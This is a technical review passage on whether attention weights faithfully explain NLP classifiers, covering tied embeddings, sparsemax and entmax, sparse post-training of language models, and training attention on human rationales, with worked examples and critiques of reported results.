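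Concatenation also raised them, to 34 and 38 per cent, making the heatmaps more plausible, but the predictions of the LSTMs and GRUs remained largely insensitive to their attention. This is probably because the attention layer can find sentiment words in the copied embeddings while the output layer still relies on the recurrent part.

A sentiment word can also be the wrong evidence. Tutek and Šnajder give an example sentence about viewers who like "difficult" films, which all their models misclassified as negative because of the word *difficult*. Heavy attention on that word would be a faithful explanation of the mistake.

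They say their methods are an improvement but "by no means foolproof", and warn that a single bad explanation could have consequences where people use the model to make decisions. Most of the datasets have no human rationales, so they call for tests on data that do. They also call for more complex models and for evaluations that involve people.

### Transformers and annotated rationales

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder extended tying to a Transformer, but they measured agreement between saliency methods and did not test attention itself. Tying raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.28–0.36, depending on the dataset, to 0.51–0.60 with DistilBERT, and from 0.52–0.72 to 0.80–0.93 with the BiLSTM.

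Jukić and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept F1 on the validation data within three points of the ordinary model. On the test data, DistilBERT's F1 changed by −1 to +2 points, and the BiLSTM lost three points on two datasets. Tying also made DistilBERT less confident, which they regard as correcting the overconfidence common in pretrained models. Two of the three researchers had devised the penalty.

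Other work on Transformers is motivated by the same concern about mixed information but changes the attention rather than the hidden states. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) adds a loss that pulls attention towards the scores of an unsupervised keyword extractor. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) scales the attention weights with a context-free score for each word.

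None of these experiments compares a tied model's attention with the words annotators marked. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) compares BiLSTM attention with human highlights on natural language inference and finds very low agreement. The attention fell mostly on punctuation, determiners and other grammatical words rather than the nouns, verbs and adjectives that people had highlighted. The study concludes that word embeddings could supply attention with useful information, which is close to the reasoning behind tying. However, inference requires a model to compare two sentences, and Tutek and Šnajder tested tying only on single texts with two possible labels.

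## Making attention sparse

Sparse attention changes the function that turns scores into weights, whereas tying and the conicity penalty change the hidden states that attention averages. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a heatmap of a long review shades many words faintly, and the reader has to guess which of them belong to the explanation. A sparse function sets the low weights to exactly zero, so the hidden states at those positions add nothing to the weighted average.

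### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a function that returns the weights closest to the scores themselves:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(\mathbf{e}) = \arg\min_{\mathbf{p}} \lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ (unrelated to Kendall's $\tau$) from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so $p_t = \max(0, e_t - \tau)$.

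Take the scores (1.0, 0.5, −0.5), for which softmax gives the weights (0.55, 0.33, 0.12). To apply sparsemax, one first finds how many positions keep any weight. With the scores in descending order, the $k$-th position keeps some if $1 + k\,e_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the $k$ highest scores:

- For $k = 1$, 1 + 1.0 = 2.0, which exceeds 1.0.
- For $k = 2$, 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0, which exceeds 1.5.
- For $k = 3$, 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which does not exceed 1.0.

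The weights of the two remaining positions must sum to one, so (1.0 − τ) + (0.5 − τ) = 1 and τ = 0.25. The sparsemax weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0). The third position would get zero weight for any score up to 0.25. In general, a score that exceeds all the others by at least 1 gets all the weight.

Sparsemax is differentiable almost everywhere, so the model can learn by ordinary backpropagation, without the sampling that hard attention often needs. For the classifier with a linear output layer, the gradient on an attention score is

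$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar{z}}\,(z_t - \bar{z}_S)\ \text{ for } t \in S, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $S$ is the set of positions with non-zero weight and $\bar{z}_S$ is the plain average of their per-position logits. As with softmax, the gradient almost vanishes when the logits are flat, so sparsemax gives training no new reason to favour informative positions. The loss also sends no correction to the score of a position outside $S$, so an overlooked word can regain weight only when training on other positions changes the shared parameters.

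### Entmax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called entmax. Its weights have the form

$$p_t = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,e_t - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

and again $\tau$ makes them sum to one. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, and softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. (This $\alpha$ is a fixed setting and has nothing to do with the attention weights $\alpha_t$.) Any value above 1 allows exact zeros without guaranteeing them. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the three scores above give (0.67, 0.32, 0.005), and the third weight reaches zero only once its score drops to about −0.64.

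Peters and colleagues used entmax in recurrent models for translation and word inflection, both for attention and for the output probabilities. They claim that sparse attention improves interpretability without reducing accuracy. In their inflection results with the larger training sets, the effect on accuracy depended on the output layer. Replacing softmax attention with sparsemax attention lowered accuracy from 93.15 to 90.98 per cent with a softmax output, but only from 94.36 to 94.05 per cent with a 1.5-entmax output.

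*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) applied entmax to Transformer attention, which allows some attention weights to be exactly zero. More recent papers use these zeros for other purposes. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) examines entmax as a way to handle long inputs, and *EntmaxKV* (2026) presents a decoding method that relies on tokens below the entmax threshold contributing nothing.

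### The case for zeros as explanations

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on SNLI, where it attended to the words of the first sentence in each pair. Accuracy was 82.20 per cent, compared with 82.08 with softmax. They called the result a "more interpretable selection", based on four example pairs. In one, the first sentence describes a boy who rides a camel through a crowded area while on the phone, and the second says that a boy is riding an animal. Only *rides*, *on* and *camel* have non-zero weight.

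The selection looks sensible, but information about the other words could reach the output without passing through attention, because the network that reads the second sentence starts from the final state of the network that reads the first. A version without attention, which used only the two final states, still reached 80.99 per cent.

Treviso and Martins (2020) give a fuller argument in *The Explanation Game*. A common way to explain a softmax model is to highlight its $k$ most heavily weighted words. They point out that this selection happens after the model has already averaged in the other words too. With sparse attention, the selection is part of the computation, and the words with non-zero weight form the explanation. They consider this arguably more faithful, because the component that provides the explanation also influences the decision.

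One study tested explanations by treating them as messages. An explainer picks some words from the text and passes them, without their order, to a simple linear classifier called the layperson. The message succeeds if the layperson's prediction matches the original model's. The study reports that attention-based explainers did better than gradients and word erasure across text classification and natural language inference. Sparse attention was also nearly as accurate as softmax attention, scoring 91.52 per cent on IMDB against 91.79.

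Treviso and Martins present this success rate as a criterion of plausibility. It can be high even when the message is unfaithful. For the review signed by the critic Marsh, for example, the message *dull, waste* would succeed even though the classifier relied on the signature.

### Zero weight on a state, full influence from the word

All of these arguments treat the hidden state at a position as equivalent to the word there, which can be misleading. If the three scores from the sparsemax example belong to the text *was a waste*, the weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0), so *waste* gets none. On their own, the words have negative-class logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. But the backward LSTM in a BiLSTM carries evidence from *waste* into both earlier states, adding 1.8 to each of their logits.

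The two states that receive attention now have logits of 2.0 and 1.9. Their weighted average is 1.975, and the model outputs a probability of 0.878. Erasing the hidden state at *waste* changes nothing because its attention weight is zero. But if the word is deleted from the input and the other two weights stay the same, the average drops to 0.175 and the probability to 0.544, so nearly all the evidence came from a word that the heatmap leaves blank.

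### Testing sparse attention on three datasets

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how far this happens in trained models. They used three of Jain and Wallace's datasets: the IMDB reviews, the sentiment sentences, and the hockey and baseball posts. They tested a BiLSTM with additive attention and a two-layer Transformer with one attention head and dot-product attention.

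They first asked how many input words influence each hidden state. For the state $\mathbf{h}_p$, they took the gradient of its length with respect to each word's embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and rescaled the gradient sizes to sum to one:

$$g_p(i) = \frac{\big\lVert \partial \lVert\mathbf{h}_p\rVert / \partial \mathbf{x}_i \big\rVert}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial \lVert\mathbf{h}_p\rVert / \partial \mathbf{x}_k \big\rVert}, \qquad \tilde{H}_p = -\frac{1}{\ln T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_p(i)\,\ln g_p(i).$$

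The normalised entropy $\tilde{H}_p$ is 0 if a single word has all the influence on the state and 1 if all $T$ words have equal influence. The table gives the mean entropy with softmax attention, then with sparsemax.

| Model | IMDB | Hockey and baseball | Sentiment sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Transformer | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.63 |

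In a 179-word review, an entropy of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 words having equal influence and the rest having none. Sparse attention largely preserved the mixing of information from different words within each state, so selecting a few states does not imply that only a few words were influential.

Entropy alone does not show how much a state depends on its own word. A state that draws 42 per cent of its influence from its own word and the rest evenly from the other 178 words also has an entropy of 0.71. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparsity encourages the encoder to mix words more thoroughly, but the entropy results do not support this. With sparsemax, entropy was lower in five of the six comparisons and 0.01 higher in the other.

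Their suspicion comes partly from another experiment, in which they pushed attention away from its original weights. When they kept the rest of the BiLSTM fixed, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a whole new model with the same aim, attention moved just as far and accuracy stayed at 0.90. They infer that the new model's encoder moved the evidence into whichever states received attention, and that a sparsity constraint could have the same effect.

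### Correlations as sparsity rises

To vary sparsity gradually, Meister and colleagues used a third function, sparsegen:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{p}} \lVert \mathbf{p} - g(\mathbf{e}) \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

If $g$ leaves the scores unchanged, this is the same as dividing them by $1 - \lambda$ and applying sparsemax. For the scores (1.0, 0.5, −0.5), $\lambda = -3$ gives (0.5, 0.375, 0.125), $\lambda = 0$ gives the sparsemax weights, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives (1, 0, 0).

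They then computed how much each input word affected the final prediction and took the entropy of those scores. This entropy should be low if sparse attention makes a model rely on a few words, but it stayed high in every setting. They also report that it rose with sparsity, but the printed correlations between $\lambda$ and the entropy were negative for every model and dataset, from −0.41 to −0.94. By their own formula, a larger $\lambda$ means sparser weights, so these correlations imply that the entropy fell as attention became sparser, though they don't show by how much.

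Finally, they repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and with deletion. These are the mean values of Kendall's $\tau$, with softmax first and sparsemax second.

| Attention compared with | IMDB | Hockey and baseball | Sentiment sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, gradients on words | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| BiLSTM, deletion of words | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
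| BiLSTM, gradients on hidden states | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 |
| Transformer, gradients on words | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.67 |
| Transformer, deletion of words | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.30 |
| Transformer, gradients on hidden states | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

They also found that the correlation with word importance on IMDB fell as $\lambda$ increased. They call this surprising and suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful. The results in the table are more mixed, with agreement with word gradients falling for the Transformer on all three datasets but rising from 0.25 to 0.45 for the BiLSTM on the sentiment sentences.

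The statistic itself also pulls the figures down. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's measure called $\tau_b$, which penalises ties that occur in only one of the two rankings. Under sparse attention, most words tie at zero, while their gradients all differ. If only $m$ of $T$ words have non-zero weight, the highest possible value is

$$\tau_b^{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(T-m)(T-m-1)}{T(T-1)}}.$$

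For a 179-word review, this ceiling is 0.69 when 50 words have nonzero weight, 0.46 when 20 do and 0.33 when 10 do. The correlation could therefore fall as sparsity rises, even if attention always selected the most influential words.

Ties also help explain the near-perfect agreement with hidden states in the BiLSTM. When sparsemax gives a state zero weight, the state's gradient is also exactly zero, so the same positions tie in both rankings. The values of 0.98 are mostly a result of the output layer ignoring states with no weight.

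The stronger evidence is the entropy of the hidden states, which supports the conclusion that sparse attention over mixed states does not identify a small set of influential words. The claim that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation has much weaker support, and Meister and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful by a different measure, and they call for further tests, such as those in *ERASER*.

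### Sparse post-training of language models

In these experiments, the encoder could mix information from different words before the final attention layer selected among the results. In a Transformer, attention also does the mixing, because each head in each layer moves information between positions, while every other component works on one position at a time. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made these heads sparse in language models that others had already trained.

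Each token has a query vector $\mathbf{q}$, a key vector $\mathbf{k}$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}$. An ordinary head computes the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ from the match between query $i$ and key $j$, and then averages the values. Draye and colleagues add a random gate to every link, or edge, between two positions:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j)\big), \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

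If the gate is 0, no value passes along that edge. The open edges keep their softmax weights without rescaling, so a head can close every gate and pass on nothing. Sparsemax cannot do this because its weights must sum to one, so at least one position always receives some weight.

Training minimises the expected number of open edges under a limit $c$ on the language-modelling loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \le c.$$

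Here $l$ runs over the layers. A multiplier on the excess $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - c$ enforces the limit. It grows when the loss is above $c$, which lets the model recover, and shrinks when the loss is below $c$, which lets more gates close. Another term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. The table describes the two main models.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
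| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, though the limits allow perplexity to rise by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo. The sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of the one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 retrieved hidden facts about as accurately as a dense version (0.919 against 0.918).

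A GPT-2 head can link at most 64 × 64 pairs of positions in a training sequence, so 0.22 per cent is at most nine edges. The model still works because each token's vector passes from layer to layer even when a head adds nothing to it.

### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues measured how many components are needed to account for a behaviour, rather than whether a reader could see the important words. Such a set of components is called a circuit. To find it, they used activation patching, which compares a prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. One prompt describes an event that lasted from the year 1363 to 13–, so the model should continue with a number above 63. The altered prompt starts in 1301. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from the altered prompt and ranked the components by how much this affected the answer. They then kept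 the top-ranked components, froze the rest, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer.

The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads to copy a sequence of letters, while the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is more informative because training had closed over 99 per cent of the edges before the search began.

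A second analysis traced how one internal feature of GPT-2 affects another through attention. For the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*, features for *large* raise the score of *small*. In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of this effect, all directly from the position of *large* to the last position, compared with more than forty heads in the original model. On average, 90 per cent of such an effect could be accounted for with 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original.

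These circuits describe the retrained model, which shared only 40 to 50 per cent of its most important heads with the original GPT-2. The two models shared 5 to 10 per cent of their edges, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when heads were matched at random. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. But a developer who wants to explain a model already in use would have to replace it with the sparse one.

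*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Draye, lists the method among ways to build models that are easier to analyse. It concludes that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. It also describes an earlier attempt to make individual neurons more interpretable, in which a later normalisation step amplified the weak signals that the design was meant to suppress. Sparse attention could have a similar loophole, because every open edge still carries a whole vector, which can hold information about many words.

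### Heatmaps and information flow

One line of work uses sparsity to produce heatmaps that assign each word a share of the credit for a prediction, while the other uses it to find circuits, which show the routes information takes between positions. The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions on heads and edges.

Tracing routes addresses the cause of the problem that Meister and colleagues identified. In the first layer, each position holds only its own word. If an analyst follows every open edge from there and finds no path from a word to the final position, no value vector can have carried that word's content to the output. A blank in a single layer's heatmap doesn't rule this out, because the content may have travelled through another position first.

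A position can still have some influence even when the path from it is missing. Draye and colleagues apply the gates after the softmax, so a position with a closed gate still counts in the normalisation. With scores of (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) and the third gate closed, the weights are (0.55, 0.33, 0). Removing the third token would change the first two weights to 0.62 and 0.38. Under sparsemax, removing a position with zero weight doesn't change the other weights, provided their scores stay the same.

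The objection to heatmaps still holds. Draye and colleagues did not compare attention with word gradients, delete input words in order of attention weight, or check the weights against human rationales. In all but the first layer of their models, an attention weight applies to a vector that may combine information from several words.

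## Training attention on human rationales

Supervised attention trains a model to put more attention weight on the words that human annotators marked as rationales. This makes heatmaps more plausible almost by construction, but not necessarily more faithful.

### A target for the attention weights

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, turn each rationale into a target distribution $A$, which divides the attention equally among the marked words. If $R$ is the set of marked positions and $|R|$ is their number, then

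$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1/|R| & t \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t A_t \ln\frac{A_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the attention weights from the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement with the annotators counts relative to the task loss. Zhong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 on their first attempt and did not change it.

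Suppose the model gives attention weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to the words *dull*, *waste* and *Marsh* in the review signed by the critic Marsh. An annotator marks *dull* and *waste*, so the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 1.26, which adds 0.38 to the loss. If the weights move to (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the divergence falls to 0.11 and the penalty to 0.03.

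The gradient of the penalty with respect to an attention score is $\lambda(\alpha_t - A_t)$, or (−0.12, −0.09, 0.21) for the original weights, so training raises the scores of *dull* and *waste* and lowers that of *Marsh*. This gradient contains no logits, so unlike the gradient of the task loss, it does not vanish when every position has the same logit. The penalty therefore rewards attention to a marked word whether or not the hidden state there affects the output.

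Later papers compare the attention weights with a mask that has a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word, using squared error or binary cross-entropy. Weights that sum to one cannot match a mask with several ones, but dividing the attention equally among the marked words again gives the lowest loss.

### Two models behind one heatmap

Suppose the hidden states at *dull*, *waste* and *Marsh* have negative-class logits of 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0. With the original attention weights, their weighted average is 2.16 and the model outputs a probability of 0.897. With the supervised weights, the average falls to 0.48 and the probability to 0.618, so the task loss pushes the model to raise the probability again.

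The model could learn that *dull* and *waste* are themselves signs of a bad review, which might raise their logits to 2.2. The heatmap would then be both plausible and faithful. But a BiLSTM could also raise those logits to 2.2 by copying the evidence from the signature into the states at *dull* and *waste*. If the state at *Marsh* has a logit of 2.0 in both cases, both models output 0.898 with the same attention weights and the same loss.

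If we delete the signature, the model that learned the two words still gives a probability of 0.900. In the model that copied the signature, the logit falls back to 0.2 and the probability to 0.550. Attention supervision does not favour either model, so only experiments can show which kind it tends to produce.

### Looking for the most influential word

Zhong and colleagues devised such an experiment, in which a model classifies the sentiment of one party in a sentence, the source, towards another, the target. They used two collections of annotated sentences. MPQA records positive, negative and neutral attitudes, and GFBF ("good for/bad for") records whether one person or event helps or harms another. The model is a BiLSTM with additive attention that also uses each word's distance from the source and the target.

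They mask each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls. The word with the largest fall is the most influential. They then imagine a reader who checks the words in descending order of attention until reaching that word. *Probes-needed* is the number of words checked, and *mass-needed* is the total attention on the words ranked above the most influential one. If four words have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the third is the most influential, probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.8. With a random ranking, mass-needed would be about 0.5.

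On GFBF, supervision improved attention by every measure. The last two columns are for sentences that the model classified correctly.

| Rationales used in training | Probes to reach a marked word | Probes to reach the most influential word | Mass above the most influential word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| All | 1.55 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

Without supervision, the mass of 0.78 is well above chance, so attention systematically favoured words that the model did not depend on. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", it favoured the target, *Medicare*, while supervised attention favoured *hurt*. The model replaces the source and target words with placeholders, so the state at *Medicare* can contain evidence about the sentiment only if the BiLSTM brings it there from neighbouring words such as *hurt*. Supervision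 seems to have moved attention from that state to the word that supplied the evidence.

On MPQA, crowdworkers found supervised attention more sensible than unsupervised attention, but it was worse than a random ranking at finding the most influential word. The crowdworkers compared heatmaps for sentences that both models had classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5. They judged supervised attention sensible 93.3 per cent of the time and unsupervised attention 87.9 per cent. When comparing the two directly, they preferred supervised attention 34.7 per cent of the time and unsupervised attention 18.0 per cent, and rated the rest as draws. Reaching the most influential word under supervised attention took 16.98 probes on average and passed over a mass of 0.688. Zhong and colleagues compare these results with chance but not with unsupervised attention, so the figures do not show whether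 supervision made attention on MPQA more or less faithful.

They suspect the length of the rationales. GFBF's average fewer than two words, while MPQA's average more than four and include words the model may not need, such as *over* in "dissatisfaction over". The target gives *over* as much attention as *dissatisfaction*. Length can only be part of the explanation, because a few surplus words inside a rationale would add only a few probes. For the average to reach 17, the most influential word must often have ranked below many words outside the rationale.

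### Plausibility and faithfulness in hate speech detection

Hate speech detection has become a common test for supervised attention, largely because of HateXplain, a benchmark that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021. It contains 20,148 social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, with the words that annotators marked as reasons. Mathew's group averaged the marks of several annotators, turned the averages into a distribution with a softmax, and trained attention to match it, according to *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025).

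Eilertsen and colleagues supervise a single attention head in BERT, head 7 of layer 8. They supervise its attention weights from the special token at the start of the text, whose final vector the classifier uses for its prediction. The penalty is 10 times the mean squared error between these weights and the mask of marked words, and it applies only to posts labeled offensive or hateful.

The table compares attention-based explanations. IoU F1 counts a match when the highlighted words and the rationale overlap by more than half of their union, and token F1 scores the match word by word. Both measure plausibility. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

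| Model | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, unsupervised | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network, 2021 supervision | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, unsupervised | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, 2021 supervision | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, one supervised head (2025) | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

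The 2021 supervision made the recurrent network's attention more plausible but left its comprehensiveness almost unchanged. On BERT, it did not even improve plausibility. Supervising one head raised IoU F1 to four times the unsupervised figure, while comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417 and sufficiency improved. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this. The unsupervised figures come from the earlier benchmark, not from the same head before supervision, so supervision may not have caused the small fall in comprehensiveness.

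On a Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, the contrast is larger. Supervised attention reached an IoU F1 of 0.716 and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. LIME, applied to an ordinary version of the same pretrained model, matched the rationales less well, with an IoU F1 of 0.586, but scored 0.909 on comprehensiveness. The supervised model therefore relied on much more than the words people had marked, although its sufficiency score was slightly better than LIME's.

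Whichever of layer 8's twelve heads was supervised, IoU F1 stayed between 0.528 and 0.551 and classification performance hardly varied. Even a penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 10 raised IoU F1 from 0.019 to 0.397 without affecting classification. Eilertsen and colleagues present the similar results across heads as robustness, but one would also expect these results if the model could reproduce the rationales in any supervised head and compute its classification elsewhere.

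In one example, a post compares refugees to rabid foxes. The supervised attention head highlighted this metaphor, which annotators had marked as the reason for the label *hate speech*. The supervised model gave that label a probability of 39 per cent, up from the unsupervised model's 7 per cent, but still predicted *offensive*. A reader looking at the highlighted words would therefore have seen the annotators' reason for a label that the model had not chosen.

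### Whether the rest of the model follows

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested directly whether a supervised model relies on the marked words. They reasoned that if it does, other explanation methods should also assign those words more importance. If only the supervised weights change, the model has probably learned to satisfy the penalty without changing how it decides.

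They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, BigBird-RoBERTa, on the sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and trained each version from 15 random seeds. In one version, they supervised the attention weights of the top layer. In another, they supervised attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the final vector.

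They also trained each version in two ways. Joint training adds the penalty to the task loss, as Zhong and colleagues do. Constrained training minimises the task loss while keeping the penalty close to the lowest value that the model can reach when it ignores the task:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} \le b.$$

The table shows how well five explanation methods rank the marked words above the others. A score of 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Gradient × input multiplies each word's embedding by its gradient. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through all the layers, using the vectors as well as the attention weights. The last column is the model's F1 on the sentiment test set.

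| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.36 |
| Top layer, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.33 |
| Top layer, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.45 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.09 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.11 |

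Supervising the top layer more than doubled the score of that layer's attention weights. ALTI's score rose somewhat, but the scores of the other three methods hardly changed, even when constrained training raised the attention score to 87.6. A layer-by-layer analysis found that the marked words had become more prominent only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model still relied on other words in the lower layers, where the penalty has no effect. This resembles copying the signature into the state at *dull*, because information from other words can still reach the prediction through the marked ones.

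Rollout covers every layer, so it is less likely to miss such computation. Joint training barely reduced this penalty, because Ferreira and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by classification performance. When they forced the penalty down, every method's score rose, which is good evidence that the model had come to rely more on the marked words. F1 fell by about three points.

None of these methods is a gold standard, and the experiment used only one model and one task, with rationales derived by rule from phrase-level sentiment labels. But the methods work in different ways, and their results all changed under constrained rollout. A shared flaw is therefore unlikely to explain why their results didn't change under top-layer supervision.

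### Better accuracy without more reliance

Supervised attention sometimes makes a model more accurate, which could be indirect evidence that the model relies on better words. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, it raised F-scores and accuracy by 4.9 to 8.3 points. The first hundred rationales, 4 to 7 per cent of those available, were enough to gain about 2.5 points.

The gains are less consistent on newer models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised the last layer's attention in BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all with between 110 and 160 million parameters. They used 14 versions of six datasets, covering tasks that included sentiment, hate speech, natural language inference and argument detection. Average F1 improved on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. BERT improved most clearly at detecting arguments on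 topics it had not seen in training, where its F1 rose by 14 per cent, from 0.69 to about 0.79. Pythia's F1 fell by 7 per cent on the same task.

If a model improves because it relies on the rationales, it should lose less confidence when given the rationales alone, so their sufficiency score should move towards zero. Kamp and colleagues tested BERT and Pythia and found that after supervision the scores were instead further from zero, more variable, or both. A known weakness of the test is that a rationale without its context is often an ungrammatical fragment unlike anything in the training data, but masking the context gave much the same result as removing it.

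Kamp and colleagues mainly asked whether sufficiency can predict when rationales will be useful for training, and found that it largely cannot. They had expected the model to do best on texts with sufficient rationales, but it was often more accurate on texts where the context added a great deal. Part of this pattern follows from how they calculate sufficiency. The score is based on the probability of the correct label, so it can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives that label more than half of the probability on the full text, which makes its prediction correct.

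Ferreira and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and reliance. On longer film reviews from another dataset, joint supervision of the top layer raised average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Constrained rollout, which did increase reliance on marked words, lowered average F1 to 89.6. Constrained supervision of gradient × input lowered it to 75.8, and results varied widely between runs. So the improvement on new data did not come from greater reliance on the words people had marked.

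### What the rationales and the encoder contribute

Training attention to match annotators can make it more faithful only if the words they marked are enough for the model to do the task. In e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, annotators tended not to mark words that appeared in both sentences. A model often has to compare those words. When it does, supervision forces it either to predict worse or to get the information from hidden states at other positions.

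In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) report that human supervision lowered performance on e-SNLI. They compared it with two substitutes that need no human annotation, using BiLSTM classifiers on e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp-Hat, a set of restaurant reviews with marked words. One substitute penalises the entropy of the attention weights, which makes them sparser. The other, semi-supervision, pulls attention towards the nouns, verbs and adjectives that a simple rule picks out.

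Supervising the attention weights directly did not work in their models. Instead, they passed each attention score through a logistic function, which gives each word an independent value between 0 and 1, and trained these values to overlap with the marked words. The classifier still used ordinary softmax weights.

Human supervision made attention more plausible on all three datasets, with little effect on F-scores outside e-SNLI. The entropy penalty was harder to control. On e-SNLI, a penalty weight of 0.06 lowered the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one example, all the attention in each of the two sentences went to a single word (*with* and *rug*).

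Semi-supervision kept performance more stable, but it could make attention only as plausible as the rule. The rule's plausibility, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators), was 0.65 on Yelp-Hat and 0.52 on HateXplain. Sentiment words are often enough to explain a restaurant review, whereas the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The rule also uses the annotations in these two tasks, weighting each word by how often annotators marked it.

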